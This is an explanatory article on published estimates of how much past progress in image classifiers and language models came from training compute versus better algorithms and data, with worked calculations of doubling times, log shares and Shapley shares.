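# How much of past AI progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms: the published estimates

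## What a compute share means and which figures are in circulation

Since about 2012, image classifiers (programs that name what a picture shows) and language models (programs that predict and write text) have improved a great deal, partly because developers trained successive models with more computing power and partly because researchers found methods that reach a given result with less. A compute share is an estimate of the percentage of this progress that came from extra computing power. The remainder is credited to better algorithms and, in some studies, to more data.

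The best-known figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who credited 60 to 95 percent of the gains in language modelling to scale. Two members of that team, Erdil and Besiroglu, had earlier found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that algorithms and compute contributed about equally to progress in image classifiers. So the common claim that two-thirds or more of AI progress came from compute is mainly a result about language models and doesn't carry over to image classifiers.

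Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, wanted measurements of this kind because experts disagreed greatly about how much progress to expect, while policymakers and industry leaders had to decide how much money and attention to give the field. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the language-model study, said in a news item from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, that as efficiency improves, more users can reach levels of performance that were beyond them a year before.

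### Training compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

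Many papers leave this number out, so researchers work it out for themselves. For language models they use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running one token through a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. For example, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this formula, its training compute was about 5.9 × 10^23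 FLOP.

The count covers one final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments and the computing later used to answer users.

### Loss, perplexity and scaling laws

To say that one model needs less compute than another "for the same performance", researchers must choose a measure of performance. For image classifiers, they usually use accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For language models, they often use cross-entropy loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a test text, so a model that gives higher probabilities to the right tokens has a lower loss.

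Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values are better for both measures. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The version that matters most for this subject is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs:

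L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. As N and D grow, both added losses shrink and L falls towards E.

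The loss falls slowly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues, who used a simpler formula without the floor, found that the loss is proportional to efficiently used compute raised to the power of about −0.05. On that formula, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and lowering it by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. This is why researchers in this field describe compute in multiples and plot it on logarithmic scales. An extra 10^20 FLOP is a large addition for a small model and negligible for a big one, while a tenfold increase has about the same effect on both.

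The formula describes how loss changes when someone enlarges a model and keeps the method fixed, and it has no term for the date. If a 2022 model reaches a lower loss than the formula predicts for a 2014 method with the same N and D, researchers want to count the difference as algorithmic progress.

### Effective compute, doubling time and compute-equivalent gain

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues' estimate of it also includes improvements in training data, because they could not separate these from better algorithms. Both let a developer reach the same loss with fewer resources. For this reason, Anson Ho called the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" in a February 2026 article for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

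Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one unit by multiplying physical training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. In an early example, Hernandez and Brown combined a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used in the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold gain in efficiency they had measured on one image-recognition task over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, which means that matching the largest 2018 runs with 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 runs. They flagged this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because it applies one task's efficiency gain to the whole field.

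The doubling time is the number of months algorithmic progress takes to double effective compute. It is also called the halving time, because the compute needed for a fixed result halves over the same period. A doubling time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), which is 2.8 for eight months and 1.7 for sixteen.

The compute-equivalent gain measures the improvement from a single innovation, while the doubling time measures progress across the field. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the gain as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the innovation and C′ is the estimated compute that the model would need to perform as well without it.

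One of their cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. The gain is smaller on other tests because tools such as a calculator help only with certain tasks.

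Toolformer's tools are a post-training enhancement, which developers add after the main training run. The 2024 language-model study excludes such enhancements, so its shares and rates describe only pre-training, the long initial run on large amounts of text.

### A rate, a log share and a share of the improvement

"The compute needed halves every eight months" is a rate, and several similar rates are in circulation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three for language models: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year (halving every 6 months) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year (every 7½ months) that Gundlach and colleagues drew from falling prices. These rates are much less certain than their agreement suggests. Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI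 newsletter is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold, though this guess also allows for post-training.

To turn a rate of algorithmic progress into a share of total progress, one also needs the growth rate of compute and a rule for dividing the credit between the two.

The simplest rule is the log share. If training compute grows 1,000-fold over some period and algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold, effective compute grows 10,000-fold. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. In powers of ten, compute contributes 3 and efficiency contributes 1, for a total of 4. Compute's log share is therefore 3/4, or 75 percent, and the algorithms' share is 25 percent. Using the raw factors of 1,000 and 10 would give compute 99 percent, which makes little sense for quantities that multiply.

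The same rate of algorithmic progress can go with very different log shares, depending on how fast compute grows. With the eight-month halving time, algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year. Compute's log share is then 61 percent if compute grows fivefold a year, but 40 percent if it only doubles. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had no part in the study, similarly told MIT CSAIL that compute will account for most of the progress as long as budgets grow at least fourfold a year, and that algorithms could become the larger contributor if that growth slows.

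A share of the improvement in a score is a different quantity, based on points on a test or a fall in perplexity, and scores rarely change in proportion to the logarithm of compute. In the invented example, a model might start at 5 percent on an exam, rise to 50 percent with a thousand times more compute, and then reach 73 percent with the tenfold efficiency gain. Compute would account for 45 of the 68 points gained, or 66 percent.

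If the same two changes are applied in the other order, the efficiency gain comes first and lifts the score only from 5 to 12, since gains are small near the bottom of the scale. Compute then supplies the remaining 61 points, or about 90 percent, though the models are the same. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged compute's share over all the orders. The result, called the Shapley share, is 78 percent in this example. The figure of 60 to 95 percent for language models is also a Shapley share and shouldn't be read as a log share.

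### The main published figures

The newest of the large studies, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers a short, recent period. It compares 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table lists its results beside the older ones. AlexNet, in the first row, is the 2012 image classifier that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks.

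| Study | Period | Sample | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 2012–2019 | Popular image classifiers, retrained | Rate: compute needed to match AlexNet | 44 times less; halves every 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | 2012–2022 | 124 image classifiers | Rate | Halves every 9 months |
| | | | Share of the improvement in accuracy | Compute 30–55%, algorithms 25–70%, the rest more data |
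| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | About 231 language models | Rate | Halves about every 8 months |
| | | | Log share of effective compute since 2014 | Compute slightly under two-thirds |
| | | | Share of the performance gain | Scale 60–95%, algorithms 5–40% |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | Oct 2022–Mar 2025 | 809 language models | Share of the differences among all models | Compute 32% |
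| | | | Share of the best model's score | Compute 77%, rising to 88% |

The 2020 study measured how quickly the compute needed to reach one old result fell. It does not give a compute share, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

The two rows that give shares of an improvement count training data differently. Erdil and Besiroglu's vision study lists the benefit of more data separately from compute, while the 60 to 95 percent in the language-model study covers both, according to Epoch AI's own summary. Adding data to compute in the vision study gives a range of roughly 30 to 75 percent for scale. That is still lower than the language-model range, but the two now overlap a good deal, so part of the apparent contrast between vision and language comes from how each study counts data.

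The 2026 study adds another type of percentage. Differences in training compute account for 32 percent of the variation among all 809 models. This figure gives small and specialised models the same weight as famous ones, and models differ for many reasons, including who built them and how their developers fine-tuned them. The 77 and 88 percent concern only the top-scoring models at the start and end of the period. Both results come from the same statistical fit and don't conflict, so people can correctly quote the paper for either a high or a low compute share.

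## Holding performance fixed: the AlexNet measurements of 2020

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick an old result and see how much less compute later methods need to reproduce it. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this with AlexNet. Their target was 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the score of the copy of AlexNet they trained themselves. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0 percent, but papers from that time didn't all test their models in the same way.

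### Retraining later models

Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of later architectures (an architecture is the layout of a network's layers and connections), trained most of them from scratch and noted when each one matched AlexNet. The compute up to that point is:

training compute = 3 × operations per picture × pictures per epoch × epochs

Training compute is the number of operations per picture, times the 1.28 million training pictures, times the number of epochs (passes through those pictures), times 3 to count the corrections to the parameters as well as the guess itself. AlexNet needed 0.77 billion operations per picture and 90 epochs, or about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. To match AlexNet's performance, EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 model whose developers supplied the training figures, needed 0.39 billion operations per picture and 4 epochs, or about 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP. That is 44 times less,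 so the compute needed halved about every 16 months over seven years.

(Other sources put AlexNet at about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, because they count a multiplication and an addition as two operations where this calculation counts one. The ratio between models stays the same.)

The table shows the models that set a new record for efficiency. Multiplying the two middle columns gives the last one, apart from rounding.

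| Model | Year | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The models saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as many operations per picture as AlexNet, but it learned so much from each picture that it needed only 8 epochs. ShuffleNet needed 24 epochs, and its saving came mostly from using far fewer operations per picture.

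Many well-known models are missing from the table because they set no record. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the target. ResNet-50, from 2015, needed less than half of AlexNet's compute but almost twice GoogLeNet's. When fully trained, though, ResNet-50 reached 92.8 percent accuracy in these tests, compared with 88.0 percent for GoogLeNet. A method that helps mainly at high accuracy can therefore look worse than an earlier one when the target is low.

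Hernandez and Brown credited the 44-fold gain to several techniques, including sparser connections between layers, better-proportioned networks and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They removed few of these techniques individually to measure their effects, so this attribution is mostly judgement. They also credited architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. The 44-fold figure excludes the compute used for such searches, which can be very large. One earlier search experiment, unrelated to EfficientNet, trained 12,800 networks and used well over 100,000 times the compute that EfficientNet needed to match AlexNet.

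### Higher accuracy and other tasks

Efficiency improved at a similar rate for a higher accuracy target. Matching ResNet-50's 92.9 percent accuracy in 2019 took about 10 times less compute than ResNet-50 had needed, a halving time of 17 months. This figure is less secure than the 44-fold reduction because the compute entries for the two models in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of efficiency records, differ by a factor of about 23, although the stated reduction is 10. A 23-fold reduction would mean a halving time of about a year. OpenAI had planned to keep the list going but last updated it on 1 June 2020, less than two months after it began.

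Progress in translation was faster. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the Transformer of 2017 matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, at translating English into French with 61 times less compute. They didn't retrain anything for this comparison. They took an estimate of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq and 3.3 × 10^18 for the Transformer's full training run, and they learned from the Transformer's developers that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20 percent of the way through:

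4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

The 61-fold gain means that the compute needed halved about every six months. But the Seq2Seq system in the comparison was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, and a single network took only about a fifth of that compute. Much of the gain therefore comes from no longer needing several networks to reach that score.

Hernandez and Brown also found an 8-fold gain in about a year for the board game Go and a 5-fold gain in two months for the video game Dota 2. They warned against comparing these rates with those for a whole field, because in both cases a single research group was improving its own recent system.

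### The first implied compute share

Calculating compute's share of progress also requires knowing how much compute grew. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated this using the training compute of prominent systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Where possible, the researchers counted operations from the published architecture. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. They found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold in total.

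Multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 gives the 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute that Hernandez and Brown called speculative. They didn't express compute's share of that growth as a percentage, but it can be calculated with the log-share rule. The base-10 logarithm of 300,000 is about 5.5 and that of 25 is about 1.4, so compute's log share is 5.5/6.9, or about 80 percent.

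This 80 percent combines growth in compute from an image classifier to a Go program with efficiency gains measured only on image classifiers. In translation, efficiency doubled every six months for three years. If it had doubled at that rate for six years, the gain would have been about 4,000-fold and compute's share about 60 percent.

People still quote the original 300,000-fold and 44-fold figures, both of which appear in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example. Combining them gives compute a 77 percent share of the progress, but they cover different periods, since only the 44-fold gain runs to 2019.

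The estimate of compute growth has also changed since 2018. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 notable systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's analysis. For nearly the same period as OpenAI, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 6.2, so the original result holds up reasonably well. For 2012 to 2022, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months.

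When both factors grow at steady rates, the log share depends only on the two doubling times:

compute's log share = T_algorithms / (T_algorithms + T_compute)

The table applies this formula with a 16-month doubling time for algorithms throughout. After 2019 that rate is an assumption.

| Compute trend | Doubling time of compute | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 82% |
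| Sevilla and colleagues, AlexNet to late 2017 | 3.7 months | 81% |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 74% |
| Sevilla and colleagues, unusually large models only, 2016–2022 | 10.7 months | 60% |
| Alex Lyzhov, 2018–2020 | More than 24 months | Less than 40% |

The first row differs a little from 80 percent because the compute and efficiency figures don't cover exactly the same months. The last row comes from an analysis by Lyzhov, which Sevilla and colleagues discuss. Lyzhov noted that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attribute both OpenAI's steep trend and Lyzhov's flat one to a few companies that began to spend far more than everyone else from late 2015. This spending steepened the trend up to 2017 and made later growth look slow.

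So the 80 percent describes a period in which compute grew unusually fast.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Training compute can grow because chips become cheaper or because developers spend more on them. In its summary of the 2020 paper, OpenAI compared the 44-fold efficiency gain only with the effect of cheaper chips. It used Moore's law, the observation that computing doubles in cost-effectiveness about every two years, which gives an 11-fold gain over seven years. On that comparison, algorithms improved more than hardware and account for 61 percent of the fall in the cost of matching AlexNet, measured in logarithms.

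This is consistent with compute's 80 percent share. Over the period when compute grew 300,000-fold, a doubling every two years from cheaper hardware gives only a 7-fold gain. The remaining factor of about 43,000 came from larger budgets and from techniques for training one model on many chips. On a log scale, cheaper hardware accounts for roughly 12 percent of the 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute, greater spending and parallel training for 67 percent, and algorithms for 20 percent.

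For a laboratory repeating an old result on a fixed budget, efficiency gains mattered more than cheaper chips, but higher spending contributed far more than either to the largest systems of 2018.

Moore's law is only a stand-in for the price of computing, but measured prices give a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, the type of chip most developers used for training. Their speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the models common in machine learning. Over seven years that is a 7- to 10-fold gain, slightly less than OpenAI assumed. The first version of the 2018 analysis, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, used an 18-month doubling for Moore's law. Even that rate would give hardware a 25-fold gain over seven years, less than the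 44-fold gain from algorithms.

Spending was important outside those years too. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the cost of the final training run grew about 3-fold a year (0.51 powers of ten) between 2009 and 2022, while cheaper hardware added only 0.12 powers of ten a year to training compute. Chips have improved faster since then. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. That would still explain only about a quarter, on a logarithmic scale, of the fivefold yearly growth in compute for the largest models.

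Some savings don't fit either category. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold, in less than a year. Part of this came from cheaper cloud computing and from using chips more fully. Hernandez and Brown's measure excludes these changes because they cut the cost without reducing the number of operations.

### How much the 44-fold figure depends on the set-up

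The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, but it had already reached 78.8 percent, almost its final score, after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

The training recipe had a larger effect on the measurements. A network's learning rate sets how large a correction it makes at each step, and the standard recipe cut this rate tenfold after every 30 epochs. At first, many of the later models matched AlexNet's performance at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore lowered the rate gradually in every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

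An argument for this adjustment is that AlexNet's developers tuned it for the score used in the comparison, while the developers of later models tuned them to do well at the end of training, not to pass that score quickly. Still, the adjustment changes the result by up to a factor of four, which is large relative to the total 44-fold gain.

These choices have a smaller effect on the log share. If the 25-fold gain is reduced in the same proportion as the drop from 44 to 30, it becomes 17-fold, and compute's share rises from 80 to 82 percent. Dividing the 25-fold gain by two to four raises compute's share to between 83 and 87 percent. The share changes so little because compute grew so much in those years. The same errors would matter more if compute had grown more slowly.

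Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the choice of target can matter more than either. If the target is easy, old methods soon reach it with extra compute alone, and better algorithms seem to add little. If the target is close to the best result so far, an old method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, or might never reach it, and algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

They illustrated this with the statistical model from their own study, using top-1 accuracy, which counts only an image classifier's single best guess. The last column shows the results of the log-share formula with compute doubling every 5.7 months.

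| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time of the compute needed | Implied log share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 58% |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 57% |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 54% |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 48% |
| 88% | 0.67 months | 11% |

At 88 percent accuracy, the compute needed would halve every 20 days, a gain of more than 200,000-fold a year. This rate comes from extrapolating old methods to an accuracy they were far from reaching. No one observed it, and a compute share based on it would mean little.

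For targets between 60 and 80 percent, however, the halving time hardly changes. This fits Hernandez and Brown's own check, which gave 16 months at AlexNet's score and 17 months at ResNet-50's. So the method is fairly stable for targets well below the scores of the best models of the day, and becomes unreliable for targets close to those scores.

The low target also can't explain why Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate, a halving every nine months, is so much faster than one every 16 months. In the same appendix, they put AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at about 63 percent, and at that level their model still gives a halving time of less than eight months. They suggested that Hernandez and Brown's retrained models had all benefited from modern software, which would hide some progress. But faster software mainly lets a chip do more operations per second, and the 2020 study counted operations. A simpler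 possibility is that the two estimates don't conflict, since the interval around the nine-month estimate runs from 4 to 25 months.

Researchers still use rates measured at fixed performance, for instance as inputs to the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). These rates vary far more for recent language models. A direct check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed for the same performance fell by anywhere from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, and the researchers considered the method "quite unreliable".

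### Capabilities that no earlier model had

Hernandez and Brown thought their method understates algorithmic progress. It measures progress only after some model has reached the target accuracy, in this case AlexNet's, so it excludes AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods. Reaching that accuracy with the methods of 2011 might have taken vastly more compute, but nobody ran that experiment, and it may have been impossible.

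Their example was Go. DQN was a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games. They suggested that just enlarging it until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Overall, they thought new capabilities might represent a further 100-fold gain in efficiency or more, so they were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more to the effective compute of the largest experiments.

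Multiplying the measured 25-fold gain by another 100 would lower compute's log share for 2012 to 2018 from 80 to 62 percent, and multiplying it by 1,000 would lower the share to about 55 percent. Both extra factors are guesses, and the choice of baseline can make them almost arbitrarily large. Nearly any modern method saves an astronomical amount of compute compared with brute-force search, which tries every possibility. Hernandez and Brown accepted that such numbers might not mean much.

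The argument suggests that a measured gain of 25- or 44-fold is closer to a lower bound on algorithmic progress in image classification than to a central estimate, so the 80 percent attributed to compute is probably too high. The size of the error depends on how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them. Hernandez and Brown proposed estimating this by fitting scaling laws to old methods and extending the curves. That avoids an experiment nobody can afford, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

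## Fitting a model to image classifiers: near-equal shares that shift with the period

In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu carried out a version of what Hernandez and Brown had proposed. They gathered published results for 124 image classifiers and fitted one formula to all of them, without retraining any models. They used the formula to predict the accuracy of combinations that never existed, such as a 2012 method trained with 2022 compute. From the fit, they calculated a rate of algorithmic progress and the share of the improvement that came from each of compute, data and algorithms.

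### The sample

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a collection of ImageNet results that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) compiled for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They took at most three models from each paper, which keeps papers that report many sizes of the same network from dominating the fit. They left out re-implementations, which pair an old method with a recent date and can make progress look slower.

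They also left out networks designed by architecture search, such as EfficientNet-b0. The compute count omits the compute spent on the search, so including these networks would attribute to algorithms some of the progress that came from compute.

They estimated training compute much as OpenAI had in 2018. When they had to calculate it from the chips used and the training time, they often assumed that the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed. If better software let later developers run their chips at 40 percent, the estimates for those models would be too low, and the fit would count the difference as algorithmic progress.

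### The formula

The fitted formula multiplies a term for effective compute by a term for effective data:

accuracy = S(a + 0.159 × t + 0.154 × ln C) × S(b + c × t + d × ln D)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, C is training compute, D is the size of the training set, and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers estimated the constants a, b, c and d from the data, along with the values 0.159 and 0.154. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows.

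Because the formula multiplies the two terms, each one sets a ceiling on accuracy. If the data term is 0.8, no amount of compute can lift accuracy above 80 percent. The year appears in both terms, so better algorithms can get more accuracy both from the same compute (compute-augmenting progress) and from the same pictures (data-augmenting progress).

For accurate models, the formula approximates the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which one part of the error shrinks as compute grows and another as data grows. Under this approximation, ten times more compute cuts the compute-limited part by about 30 percent, and a year of better algorithms cuts it by about 15 percent.

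### From the coefficients to a doubling time

Doubling a model's training compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to the number in the first brackets. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159. Algorithms therefore do as much as a doubling of compute in

0.107 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years ≈ 8 months

Erdil and Besiroglu reported a doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. They got these figures by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data to see how the result varies. The 8.95 months is the mean across resamples. It is higher than the 8 months from the main coefficients because the year coefficient is in the denominator, so resamples with a small year coefficient give very long doubling times and raise the mean.

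A doubling every 8.95 months is a 2.5-fold gain a year, with an interval from 1.4-fold to about 10-fold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses the same central rate, expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that algorithmic innovation expands the effective compute budget by the equivalent of about 101 percent each year. That figure is the ratio of the year coefficient to the compute coefficient, so it is in natural-log units. It corresponds to growth by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year. Effective compute therefore doubles in a little over 8 months, rather than the 12 months that an ordinary 101 percent increase would imply.

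The matching estimate for data is 38 percent a year, again in log units, with an interval from −47 to 134 percent. Because the interval includes zero, the fit doesn't show that later methods used data more efficiently.

### How Shapley shares work

Averaging over orders, which turns the fit into Shapley shares, is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. A second invented example shows what happens to gains that need both factors. Suppose an old model reaches 60 percent accuracy. More compute alone would raise that to 68 percent, better algorithms alone would raise it to 72 percent, and both together raise it to 84 percent, a total gain of 24 points.

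| Order of the changes | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 68 − 60 = 8 | 84 − 68 = 16 |
| Algorithms first | 84 − 72 = 12 | 72 − 60 = 12 |
| Average | 10 | 14 |
| Share of the 24 points | 42% | 58% |

On their own, the two changes would add 8 and 12 points, for a total of 20. The other 4 points appear only when a model has both more compute and better algorithms, and the Shapley rule gives each factor half of them. This equal split is a convention, chosen because it treats the factors alike, and no measurement could confirm it.

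With data as a third factor, there are six possible orders for updating them and eight combinations of old and new inputs. Only two of the eight are real models, the starting one and the final one. The formula has to predict the other six, such as a 2012 method trained with 2022 compute on 2012 data. The accuracy of a published share therefore depends on the formula's predictions for models that nobody built.

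### What the shares are for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated shares for eleven pairs of well-known models. ResNet-50 is the 2015 network from Hernandez and Brown's comparison, and ResNeXt-101 is a larger, related network published about a year later. BiT-L, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are much bigger Google networks from 2019 to 2022, first trained on image datasets far larger than the standard ImageNet training set. The last column adds the compute and data shares.

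| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data | Compute plus data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change | 35% |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change | 29% |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% | 59% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% | 56% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% | 65% |
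| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 70% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% | 70% |

The usual summary is that compute and algorithms contributed about equally. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a short account of the study, attributes roughly 45 percent of the improvement to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data. Those shares fit the three rows that run from AlexNet to a late model, which cover most of the decade, but not the other rows, where algorithms account for about two-thirds or more of the improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets and about a third or less from the ResNets onwards.

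Erdil and Besiroglu described this as algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute scaling mattering more later. Their formula assumes that algorithms improved at the same rate every year, so the shift is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed down. Algorithms get a high share between AlexNet and the ResNets because the training set stayed the same size and compute grew comparatively little.

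Among the nine pairs that end in a late model, compute's share averages 45 percent whether the pair starts with AlexNet or with one of the two ResNets. Moving the start forward from AlexNet to the ResNets lowers the algorithms' average share from 42 percent to 31 percent and raises data's from 13 percent to 24 percent.

Splitting the decade in two also changes the result. From AlexNet to ViT-e, accuracy rose by 27.6 points, 17.6 before ResNeXt-101 and 10.0 after it. The split calculation attributes 71 percent of the early gain and 30 percent of the later gain to algorithms. Together these are about 15.5 points, or 56 percent of the total, compared with 42 percent when the calculation is done in a single step. Splitting at ResNet-50 instead gives about 50 percent.

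The answers differ because the single step involves more extreme combinations, such as AlexNet's methods with ViT-e's compute, which the calculation in two stages never needs. Neither answer is wrong. But someone who adds up shares from successive periods shouldn't expect to get the share for the whole. (The paper's own table lists a gain of 24.0 points from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101. The other rows all imply 17.6, so this looks like an error in that column. The shares come from the formula's predictions, so the slip need not affect them.)

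### When scaling gets two-thirds of the credit

Compute alone accounts for at most 49.8 percent of progress in the table, although Erdil and Besiroglu gave its range as 30 to 55 percent. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that two-thirds of progress came from compute. It can support "two-thirds from scaling", but only if data is counted together with compute and the comparison starts from a late model.

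Compute and data together account for 65 to 69 percent of the progress when the starting model is ResNet-50, and 70 to 75 percent when it is ResNeXt-101. The highest share is for BiT-L, with 49.8 percent from compute and 25.4 percent from data. From AlexNet to the same late models, the combined share is 56 to 59 percent, which is less than two-thirds.

One argument for adding compute and data together is that collecting more pictures, like renting more chips, uses more resources but doesn't require a new idea. Larger training sets also tend to need more compute, because the network has more pictures to process. The argument against is that the two resources have different limits. A laboratory that can afford many chips may have no access to hundreds of millions of labelled pictures, and a policy that restricts chips would affect only one of the inputs.

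The language-model range from Ho and colleagues includes data, so the combined figure is also the right one to compare with it. The combined figure is a little under 60 percent for most of the decade, while compute alone would be about 45 percent.

### Equal shares of accuracy, unequal growth in effective compute

These are shares of the gain in accuracy. Compute's log share is higher, at 61 percent, if algorithms double effective compute every 8.95 months and training compute doubles every 5.7 months, as it did from 2012 to 2022 according to Sevilla and colleagues.

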